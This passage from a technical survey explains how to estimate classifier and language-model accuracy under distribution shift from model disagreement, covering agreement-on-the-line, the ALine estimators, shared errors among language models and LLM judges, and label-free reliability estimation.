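Yu and colleagues also found evidence that calibration isn't essential. They measured CACE on ImageNet and two shifted datasets. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of ImageNet's classes, such as cartoons and toys, and RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experimental batches. CACE was much higher on both than on ImageNet, but the rank correlation between agreement and true accuracy was still 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1. The correlation was higher on RxRx1 even though calibration was worse there.

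This result does not support the two-run estimate, because the method in the benchmark compares models with different architectures and relies on a linear relation across many of them, whereas the two-run method compares two training runs of one network. Yu and colleagues conclude only that agreement does not necessarily need calibration to predict performance, and they score those predictions by rank correlation.

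Estimating a model's error from disagreement requires the disagreement rate to equal the error rate, but ranking models only requires disagreement to be higher for models with higher error. Suppose three networks have error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and two training runs of each network share three quarters of their mistakes. By the formula for two classes, their disagreement rates are 10%, 15% and 20%, which rank the networks correctly but are half the true error rates.

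Ranking networks by disagreement can also give the wrong order if the overlap in mistakes between runs differs from network to network. If two runs of the worst network share 90% of their mistakes, they disagree on only 8% of inputs, and the worst network appears to be the best. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' networks, trained on photographs, disagreed more on paintings than on sketches, although their error was 33% on paintings and 72% on sketches.

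## Agreement-on-the-line across a set of models

The two-run method uses disagreement as its estimate of error, so the estimate is wrong when the runs share too many or too few mistakes. With a larger set of models, an evaluator no longer needs disagreement to equal error. The evaluator measures how agreement between pairs of models changes from source to target, then assumes that accuracy changes in the same way.

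### Accuracy-on-the-line

The idea builds on an earlier finding about accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors and random forests to vision transformers, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. The R² was 0.995 for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on the re-collected CIFAR-10.1, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years (fMoW). Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the same line. Pretraining on other data sometimes produced a different line.

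The lines are straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so equal gains in source accuracy can't keep producing equal gains in target accuracy. Miller and colleagues therefore apply the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve that has this share of the area below it. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 95% into 1.645. The scale stretches differences near 100%: going from 50% to 54% counts as 0.10, and going from 95% to 99% counts as 0.68. The line is then

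Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

with slope a and bias b.

When such a line exists, the model with the highest source accuracy is also likely to be the best on the target. But finding the line this way requires target labels, and some shifts have no line. On Camelyon17, models with 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

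### The same line for agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, made the same kind of plot with agreement in place of accuracy. Each point stands for a pair of neural networks, often with different architectures, and shows how often the two predict the same class on source inputs and on target inputs. Across more than 20 shifts and hundreds of networks, they report three properties:

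1. When source and target accuracy have a strong linear relation, so do source and target agreement.
2. The two lines then have almost the same slope and bias.
3. When the relation for accuracy is weak, the relation for agreement is weak too.

Here are the fitted lines for six of the shifts, on the probit scale:

| Target data | Accuracy: slope, bias | R² | Agreement: slope, bias | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
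| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| fMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam (animal photographs) | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |

The agreement and accuracy lines for Camelyon17 nearly coincide. For a source accuracy of 95%, the agreement line gives 75.9% and the accuracy line 74.5%. This is of little use, however, because the models are scattered far above and below both lines.

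Baek and colleagues tested whether the slopes of the agreement and accuracy lines differ by drawing 1,000 random subsets of ten models. Among the six shifts with strong relations, the difference was statistically significant only for CIFAR-10.2. But at a source accuracy of 95%, the agreement line lies above the accuracy line on all six, so estimates based on the agreement line will tend to be too high. The gap is 0.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 4 points on CIFAR-10.2.

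Agreement-on-the-line does not follow from the GDE, which covers only runs of one training procedure. Two networks with different architectures can agree much more or much less often than they are right. Yet the linear relationship between source and target agreement was nearly the same as the one between source and target accuracy, even for pairs of inaccurate networks.

The pattern also appeared in reading comprehension, where 99 language models trained on Wikipedia questions answered questions about Amazon reviews. Baek and colleagues measured F1 there instead of accuracy, and the agreement line had an R² of 0.94. F1 can also be the better measure when classes are imbalanced, because a model that calls every patch normal is 95% accurate if 95% of patches are normal. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of shifts in tabular data, therefore plots the models' macro F1, which is F1 averaged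 over the classes, alongside their accuracy.

### ALine-S and ALine-D

Two estimators use the agreement line. The simpler one, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Collect several neural networks trained on the source data.
2. For every pair, compute agreement on the source validation inputs and on the unlabeled target inputs.
3. Convert both rates to the probit scale and fit a line by least squares, which gives a and b.
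4. Measure the source accuracy of the network of interest, convert it, apply the line and convert the result back.

For a network with 95% source accuracy, the probit-scaled accuracy is 1.645. The agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 maps this to 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 88.6%. The accuracy line, which an evaluator could fit only with target labels, gives 87.9%.

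ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two networks with the same source accuracy. ALine-D separates them by using each network's own agreement with the others. Write z for the probit transform, S for source and T for target. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, then for every pair of networks h and h′

½ z(acc_T(h)) + ½ z(acc_T(h′)) = z(agr_T) + a × [½ z(acc_S(h)) + ½ z(acc_S(h′)) − z(agr_S)],

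where agr is the agreement between h and h′. Everything on the right can be computed without target labels. The two target accuracies on the left are unknown.

Each pair of networks gives one equation, so two networks give one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. ALine-D therefore needs at least three networks. Suppose the right-hand sides for networks A, B and C are 1.20 for A and B, 1.10 for A and C, and 1.00 for B and C. Network A's value is then 1.20 + 1.10 − 1.00 = 1.30, B's is 1.10 and C's is 0.90. Converting these values back to accuracies gives estimates of 90.3%, 86.4% and 81.6%. With more than three networks, there are more equations than unknowns, so ALine-D fits the values by least squares.

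Solving the least-squares problem for n networks shows how the two estimators differ:

z(ALine-D estimate) = z(ALine-S estimate) + 2/(n − 2) × (sum of the network's residuals).

A residual is the vertical distance of a pair's point from the agreement line, and it is negative if the point is below the line. Suppose the 95% network belongs to a set of ten, and its nine pairs lie 0.04 below the line on average, so their residuals sum to −0.36. The correction is 2/8 × (−0.36), or −0.09, and the estimate falls from 88.6% to 86.8%. ALine-D thus lowers the estimate for a network that agrees with the others on the target less than the line predicts.

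### How accurate the estimates are

Baek and colleagues compared both versions with ATC, using negative entropy as its score, and with plain agreement, which reports a pair's agreement on the target as its average accuracy. The errors are MAE in percentage points:

| Target data | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
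| ImageNet-V2 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| fMoW | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| *No clear line:* | | | | |
| Camelyon17 | 8.31 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 6.01 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

On the eight shifts with a line, ALine-D's error ranges from 0.3 to 3.9 points. The error on CIFAR-10.2 exceeds the 2-point maximum given for such shifts in the paper's introduction, and is about the size we would expect from the gap between the two CIFAR-10.2 lines.

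ALine-D is far more accurate than plain agreement on these eight shifts, but only slightly more accurate than ATC. Its average error is 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for ATC, and without RxRx1 the averages are 1.65 and 1.72. However, in Baek and colleagues' plots, ATC was usually inaccurate for networks that did badly on the target, whereas ALine-D was about equally accurate for good and bad networks.

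On the two shifts without a line, iWildCam and Camelyon17, ALine-D is off by about 5 points. Baek and colleagues say it still beats every other method there, but average confidence did slightly better on iWildCam, with an error of 4.46 points. The Camelyon17 result may depend on the set of networks. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports an error of 13.5 points for ALine-D on Camelyon17 with another set, compared with 12.0 for plain agreement.

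Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so Baek and colleagues also tried using checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different stages of its training. They saved a ResNet-18 every five epochs on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 every epoch on ImageNet, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Agreement between checkpoints gave nearly the same line as accuracy, so someone who has checkpoints of one network can use the method without training others. ALine-D's error was higher with checkpoints than with independently trained networks, at 2.2 points compared with 1.1 on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 compared with 2.1 on ImageNet-V2.

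### A warning that needs no labels

The output of a confidence-based estimator doesn't show whether the estimator's assumptions hold. With ALine, the user can check how closely the agreement points fit their line before trusting the estimate. If the points are widely scattered, the third property suggests that accuracy is scattered too. On Camelyon17, the agreement line had an R² of 0.226, so an evaluator would have had good reason to distrust the estimate without any labels from the new hospital.

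This check relies on a pattern seen across benchmarks, which has not been proved. Baek and colleagues called a relation strong if R² was at least 0.95 and weak if it was at most 0.75, but they chose those cutoffs only to sort their eight main shifts. In their wider tests, the two lines gradually moved closer together as R² rose. At an intermediate R², such as 0.85, the evaluator therefore has to judge how much error is acceptable.

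The check also works only for some kinds of model. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, the accuracies of logistic regression, random forests, nearest neighbors and kernel methods fell on the same line as those of neural networks. Pairs of models from these other families often had linear agreement too, but its slope and bias differed from those of the accuracy line, so ALine would have given wrong estimates despite the good fit. Neural networks were the only family whose agreement and accuracy lines matched. Random features models, which are networks with a fixed random first layer, came close on CIFAR-10.2.

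### Why accuracy can follow a line

Miller and colleagues explain accuracy-on-the-line with a simple model. Two classes are equally common, and their features are normally distributed around μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has source accuracy

Φ(θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)).

The fraction inside Φ compares the gap between the classes' scores with how much the scores vary within a class. Suppose the shift multiplies the means by α and the standard deviations by γ, leaving all directions unchanged. This multiplies the fraction by α/γ for every θ, so all linear classifiers lie on a line through zero with slope α/γ. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a source accuracy of 95% becomes a target accuracy of 87.5%.

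The line breaks down if the shift changes the shape of the covariance. For example, adding equal noise to every feature hurts a classifier more if it relies on features with little natural variation. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The R² between source and target accuracy was 0.44 with noise that was the same in all directions and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images. Baek and colleagues repeated the test with agreement and also found a closer linear fit when the noise matched the images' covariance.

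Kim and colleagues found that test-time adaptation can restore the linear trend where it is missing. This technique updates a network on the unlabeled target data, for example by recomputing the averages that its normalization layers use to rescale features. One method, TENT, also adjusts these layers to make the predictions more certain. On Camelyon17, TENT raised the R² for agreement from 0.15 to 0.97 and the R² for accuracy from 0.33 to 0.97. ALine-D's estimation error fell from 13.5 points to 2.3, and ATC's fell from 14.9 to 3.0. The networks' average error rate also fell, from 34% to 14%.

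The simple model helps explain the effect. Kim and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, to compare the directions of the class means in the networks' features for clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images. The similarity averaged 0.69 before adaptation with TENT and 0.99 after. For the covariances, it rose from 0.75 to 0.97. The shift was then almost purely a change of scale, and the slope predicted from that change, 0.75, was close to the observed 0.78. The line can be tight even when a large accuracy gap remains, as on ImageNet images with shot noise, where accuracy after adaptation was still about 40 points lower than on clean images.

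Adaptation has limits. On iWildCam, ALine-D's error was almost the same with TENT (3.0 points) as without it (2.8). A method that updated only the final layer gave an agreement R² of 0.46 on noisy CIFAR-10. The estimate also applies only to the adapted network, not the original. The evaluator must keep some source data to adapt and test the network on both distributions, although 5% of the data worked nearly as well as all of it.

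### When the two lines differ

The model of normally distributed classes concerns accuracy and leaves open why agreement should follow the same line. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, study that question for random features models that predict a number. They measure error and disagreement as average squared differences. In the limit of large models and datasets, they prove that

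target disagreement = a × source disagreement + b,

provided that the model has more random features than training examples and that training uses no regularization (a penalty on large weights). With regularization the relation is only approximate, and with fewer features than examples there is no line. The result also depends on what differs between the two models. It holds if they have different random features, whether or not they share training data, but fails if they share the features and differ only in their data.

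The line for error has the same slope, but its intercept can be different. Suppose both slopes are 1.5, the intercept is 0 for disagreement and 0.05 for error, and a model's source error is 0.10. The disagreement line predicts a target error of 0.15, but the true value is 0.20. Even a perfect fit for disagreement would not reveal the mistake. This theory doesn't cover deep networks, where Baek and colleagues found that the two intercepts were close. It is still unclear when the two lines coincide. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), a theoretical study of when independently trained models agree, still describes the linear relation as something researchers have observed in some cases.

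Lee and colleagues found two shifts where the warning sign failed. They trained random features models on data from one Camelyon17 hospital and tested them on data from another, and they trained others on a small version of ImageNet and tested them on images with added fog. Disagreement followed a line under both shifts, but error showed no clear linear trend. They attribute this to concept shift, which affects error but not disagreement, because disagreement doesn't depend on the labels.

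ALine can overestimate accuracy when the labeling changes but the images do not. Suppose a new hospital's patches look exactly like the old ones, but its pathologists give a random tenth of them the opposite label. Every pair of networks agrees as often as before, so the agreement line has slope 1, bias 0 and a perfect fit. For a network with 95% source accuracy, ALine therefore estimates 95% accuracy at the new hospital. The true accuracy there is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%.

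### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

The line relating source and target accuracy can also slope downward. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks trained with different seeds, froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same frozen network, those with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The differences in source accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of models with a penalty that pushed each model to rely on different features. These models covered a wider range and showed the downward trend clearly, along with a separate group of models that trended upward.

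Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse trends because of the models they chose. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten frozen networks together, the points formed a near-vertical band and the inverse trends were no longer visible. They found inverse trends to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, including one of bird photographs in which the background is a spurious feature.

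In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify memorizing wrong labels as another cause. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious feature, and gave half of the training images noisy labels. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, source and target accuracy were inversely related. The relation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when early stopping or regularization kept the networks from fitting all the noisy labels. On colored digits, the relation was likewise positive at low noise and negative at high noise.

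To memorize wrong labels, a network has to use many features that are unrelated to the class. Each has a small effect, but a shift can change them all in directions that push the network toward the wrong prediction. Suppose a linear classifier gives a patch a score of 2, where a positive score means tumor. Each irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves each one by an average of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. With 20 such features, the score falls by about 1 and the prediction usually stays the same, but with 100 it falls by about 5 and the prediction changes. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on target error that grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

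Both studies compare accuracies, not agreement, so they do not show whether a poor agreement fit would have warned the user. A constructed example shows that this warning may not appear. Suppose the color of a patch indicates the right class for 95% of source patches but only 20% of target patches, while the shape of its cells indicates the right class for 80% of both. The two cues err independently. Five networks classify by color on a random 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of patches and by shape on the rest.

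Two of these networks disagree only if they follow different cues and the cues conflict. The cues conflict on 23% of source patches and 68% of target patches, so every pair's disagreement rises by the same factor of about three. The agreement points lie almost exactly on a rising line, with an R² of 0.996 on the probit scale. ALine-S then ranks the networks in reverse order:

| Patches on which the network follows color | Source accuracy | True target accuracy | ALine-S estimate |
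|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5% | 74% | 46% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 26% | 82% |

Real networks are less orderly than those in the example, and the fit was a warning sign on Camelyon17 when Baek and colleagues used a large, mixed set of networks. The danger may be greater with checkpoints from a single run, because Teney and colleagues found their inverse trends by comparing models that shared a frozen network and differed only in how long the last layer had trained. An evaluator can reduce the risk by adding independently trained networks to the set and by checking whether any network has fitted noisy training labels perfectly. These precautions don't require target labels, but they would not have revealed the problem with the five networks in the example.

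## When models share pretraining and make the same errors

Comparing two models' predictions can't reveal a mistake when both give the same wrong answer. ALine and the two-run estimate therefore depend on how many mistakes the models share. That number may be large when the models started from the same pretrained network or were trained on mostly the same text.

### What disagreement leaves out

Suppose two classifiers have error rates e₁ and e₂. Let J be the probability that both are wrong on the same input, and S the probability that both give the same wrong answer. They disagree in two situations:

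- Exactly one is wrong. This has probability e₁ + e₂ − 2J, because each error rate includes the inputs that both get wrong.
- Both are wrong but give different answers. This has probability J − S.

Adding the two gives

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − J − S.

With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so S equals J and this reduces to the formula given for two training runs. If each classifier is wrong on 20% of inputs, the disagreement rates are:

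| Mistakes in common | Both wrong (J) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| As many as independence predicts | 4% | 32% |
| Half | 10% | 20% |
| Nine tenths | 18% | 4% |

Disagreement equals the error rate only in the middle row. When the models' mistakes are independent, disagreement is far higher than the error rate, so finding more shared mistakes than chance predicts is not enough to show that disagreement underestimates the error.

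With more classes, the required overlap also depends on how often the wrong answers match. Let both models have error rate e, let r be the share of one model's mistakes that fall on inputs the other also gets wrong, and let c be the share of those joint mistakes on which the answers match. Then

disagreement = e × (2 − r(1 + c)),

which equals e when r(1 + c) = 1. If wrong answers match 60% of the time, for example, r must be 62.5%.

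Since J and S cannot be negative, the two models' average error is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 20% of inputs, their average error is at least 10%. Disagreement gives no upper bound on the error, since identical models never disagree, however often they are wrong.

Shared mistakes affect ALine less, as long as the shift does not change the proportion of mistakes that are shared. Suppose a shift triples the error of two binary classifiers from 10% to 30%. If they share half of their mistakes before and after, disagreement rises from 10% to 30%. If they share three quarters, it rises from 5% to 15%. In both cases disagreement triples, as the error does. But if they start by sharing half and then make all their new mistakes together, J, the rate at which both are wrong, rises from 5% to 25% and disagreement stays at 10%. ALine would then show no loss of accuracy,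 although accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

### Agreement-on-the-line in fine-tuned models

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data, such as captioned images or web text. Developers often adapt one to a task by adding a new output layer, called a head. They then train only the head (linear probing) or also update the rest of the network in small steps (full fine-tuning). Classifiers adapted from the same foundation model have nearly the same weights, so we might expect them to make the same errors on unfamiliar data.

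*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether the agreement line still matches the accuracy line for such classifiers. The image classifiers were linear heads on CLIP, and the language models were fully fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M. The researchers varied one thing at a time between runs: the head's random starting weights, the order of the training data, or which random 10% of the training data was used. They also stopped the runs at different times to get a range of accuracies.

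Only randomly initializing the heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. When the runs differed in data order or data subset, the agreement line lay too close to the diagonal, where source and target agreement are equal. The models were less accurate on the target data than on the source data but agreed almost as often.

The paper gives ALine's errors as mean absolute percentage error, which divides each gap by the true value. An estimate of 55% for a true accuracy of 50% counts as an error of 10%, not 5 points, so these figures are always at least as large as the MAE would be:

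| What differs between runs | CIFAR-10, corrupted | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Random heads have a clear advantage for linear probing and a modest one for the sentence pairs. They also gave the lowest error with fully fine-tuned CLIP models on corrupted CIFAR-10, at 29%, compared with 34% for data subsets and 70% for data order. An error of 29% is still too large for most purposes.

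The paper offers no theory of why the head matters so much. One plausible reason is that training adjusts a head mainly along features that vary in the source data and leaves its other weights near their random starting values. If the target data vary along those other features, a head's mistakes there depend on its starting weights, so heads that share starting weights also share mistakes. The choice of what to vary mattered much less for networks trained from scratch for a long time. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs gave matching lines with all three kinds of variation.

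Using different foundation models also works, at least for language. The researchers fine-tuned eleven models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, which were pretrained on different mixtures of text. All eleven fell on one accuracy line, and the agreement line matched it, so the differences in pretraining did not make the models agree too little. This is less likely to work for image models, whose accuracy line can depend on the pretraining data.

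With sets of models built in these ways, ALine compared with ATC and plain agreement as follows (percentage errors again):

| Target data | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 17.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 22.2 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 7.3 | 14.3 | 12.2 | 141.3 |
| OfficeHome, product photos | 11.8 | 14.6 | 84.2 | 39.9 |
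| Questions on Amazon reviews | 4.9 | 3.6 | 24.4 | 26.5 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

ALine did best on most of these, though ATC was much better on ImageNet-V2. The comparison on the review questions is not quite fair to ATC, because it has no version for F1 and was used to estimate the share of exactly correct answers instead.

The table leaves out every shift where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, including some where ALine-D did much worse than ATC. On CIFAR-100 images with a glass-blur effect, ALine-D's error was 66%, compared with 25% for ATC, even though R² was 0.93. On ImageNet with the same effect, R² was 0.87, and the errors were 74% for ALine-D and 16% for ATC. For fine-tuned models, an R² around 0.9 is a reason to use another method. A poor fit does not always lead to a bad estimate, though. Camelyon17 had the worst fit, with an R² of 0.59,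 but ALine-D's error was only 10%.

These results don't support using ALine on models that have not been fine-tuned. When the researchers prompted checkpoints of the language model OLMo 7B without fine-tuning them, the linear relation was weak for both performance and agreement. They did not test long written answers.

### Different language models, same wrong answers

One could seek more independent opinions by using language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. This rate is c in the formula above.

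On the public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice among the wrong options. On Stanford's public HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second exceeded the random rate.

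Shared origins explain some of this. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer was associated with an agreement rate 6.6 points higher, and having the same base architecture with a rate 7.6 points higher. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An evaluator therefore can't rely on company names to find independent models.

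More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. From the HELM regression, we can calculate a predicted rate of 74% for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% for two that are one standard deviation less accurate. Part of this may come from errors in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and count as making the same mistake.

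These rates do not measure r, which is how often two models are wrong on the same questions. If c is 60%, disagreement is 0.72 times the error rate when r is 80%, but 1.2 times when r is 50%. Disagreement between language models can therefore still overestimate their error.

The same algebra describes what happens when one language model grades another by comparing answers. The grade is the rate of agreement with the judge, and

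agreement with the judge − true accuracy = J + S − the judge's error rate.

Suppose a judge has a 20% error rate. It and a model with 60% accuracy might both be wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 10% of all questions. The model's grade is then 65%, which is 5 points too high. A model with 90% accuracy makes fewer mistakes, so the two might both be wrong on only 7% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 5%. Its grade is then 82%, which is 8 points too low. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the leaderboards, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

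A figure from forecasting sounds higher but is weaker evidence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events with known outcomes, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so the same outcome enters both models' errors and makes them correlate. If two models gave unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

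### Consistent but wrong answers

We can run a check with less compute by asking a single model the same question in several forms. Its answers all come from the same weights, so we would expect the most shared error here.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested how consistently GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions from financial exams and reports. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, with three versions of each alteration. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, a common cutoff for accepting an answer. In 78% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

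Consistent answers were still wrong less often. The reported counts give an error rate of 5.8% for consistent answers and 33.7% for inconsistent ones. Keeping only consistent answers would cut the error rate by about a third, but most of the mistakes would remain among the accepted answers, and asking the model again would not remove them.

The share of consistent answers would have been a good estimate of overall accuracy here, at 89.7% compared with a true accuracy of 91.3%. The consistent wrong answers and the inconsistent right answers nearly canceled, as ATC's two kinds of miscount can, but they may not cancel on other data.

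Zhang and colleagues also compared the two models on 4,264 items. Both were consistently wrong on 159, and the paper calculates that independent errors would give 45. But 45 appears to be the expected number of shared errors of any kind, because it implies that each model was wrong on about 10% of items, roughly twice the overall rate of consistent errors. If so, it should be compared with the 282 items that both models got wrong, consistently or not, which is about six times the expected number. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the items as independent, although they are different versions of at most 800 questions.

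A vote between the two models cannot correct these shared mistakes. Their disagreement rate may or may not underestimate the error. Each model is wrong on about 10% of items and both are wrong on 6.6%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 7% to 14% of items, depending on how often their shared mistakes were the same wrong answer.

### When agreement tracks accuracy

Agreement predicted accuracy almost perfectly in an experiment on eye charts. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed four commercial chatbots charts of the letter E turned in different directions and asked which way each letter faced. They ran each chatbot in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, and took the most common answer across all models, modes and operators as the consensus. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with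 the consensus correlated with true accuracy at 0.998. GPT in fast mode agreed with the consensus on 97.2% of letters and was right on 97.0%. For Grok the figures were 67.7% and 64.1%, and for Gemini 44.2% and 43.0%.

Self-consistency failed on the same charts. In fast mode, Gemini gave one direction for the whole chart in 96% of trials on charts where every letter faced the same way, but it was right on only 43% of letters overall.

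Replacing the judge with the consensus in the judge's formula explains the difference. J cannot exceed the consensus's error rate, and S cannot exceed J, so agreement with the consensus differs from a model's accuracy by at most the consensus's error rate. If the consensus is nearly always right, it works almost as well as an answer key, even if some of the models are very bad.

The consensus was mostly right here because the models that failed tended to fail differently. On the chart of upward-facing letters, Claude in fast mode got every letter wrong, mostly reading them as facing down, while Gemini tended to misread them as facing right. GPT read that chart well in both modes. If most of the models had shared Gemini's tendency, the consensus would have been wrong and GPT would have received a low score for its correct answers. Wasif and colleagues warn of this problem too, and note that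 the match is slightly too good because each model helped form the consensus that scored it.

These models also varied widely in accuracy, from 43% to 97%, so a consensus with an error rate of a few percent could hardly change their order. An evaluator choosing between two models at 90% and 92% needs a much more accurate consensus, but in Kim and colleagues' data, strong models' wrong answers coincided most.

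A second result, from Ali's *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), seems to point toward independence but needs careful reading. Ali gave 24 language models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what one overall level of skill would explain. The largest group came from a preference for certain answer letters, chiefly in one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali rotated the options and counted a question as correct only if the model was right in all four positions, only a marginal pattern remained, and it depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-identical releases.

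This does not mean that the models' errors were independent. Models that differ only in skill still fail together on hard questions. Suppose two models are always right on half of the questions and wrong on 40% of the other half, independently of each other. Each has an error rate of 20%, and they are both wrong on 8% of questions, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent over the whole set. Ali's test records only whether an answer is right, so it cannot detect two models choosing the same wrong option, which is what Kim and colleagues measured. In simulations, the test also missed a second skill half as strong as the first about four-fifths of the time.

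### Estimating each model's reliability without labels

With three or more models, one can go beyond a consensus and solve for each model's accuracy. Suppose there are two classes and the models' errors are independent. Write aᵢⱼ for the agreement between models i and j, and pᵢ for the accuracy of model i. Then

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

Three models give three equations for three unknowns, and

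(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1).

If models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24, or 0.64. Model 1's accuracy is therefore 90%, and the other two models' accuracies are 80% and 70%. These estimates also depend on the assumption that the models are mostly better than chance, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates.

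Shared errors break this calculation in a predictable way. Suppose some new kind of input makes up 10% of the data and all three models give the same wrong answer on it, while everything else stays as before:

| | True accuracy | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81% | 90% |
| Model 2 | 72% | 83% |
| Model 3 | 63% | 74% |

The order is still right, but each estimate is about 10 points too high.

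*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version to nine language models with up to 3 billion parameters. This version builds on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining the judgments of human observers, and it also assumes that errors are independent given the right answer. It starts with a guess at each model's reliability and uses those guesses to compute how probable each candidate answer is. It then resets each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers that model gave, and repeats both calculations until the numbers settle.

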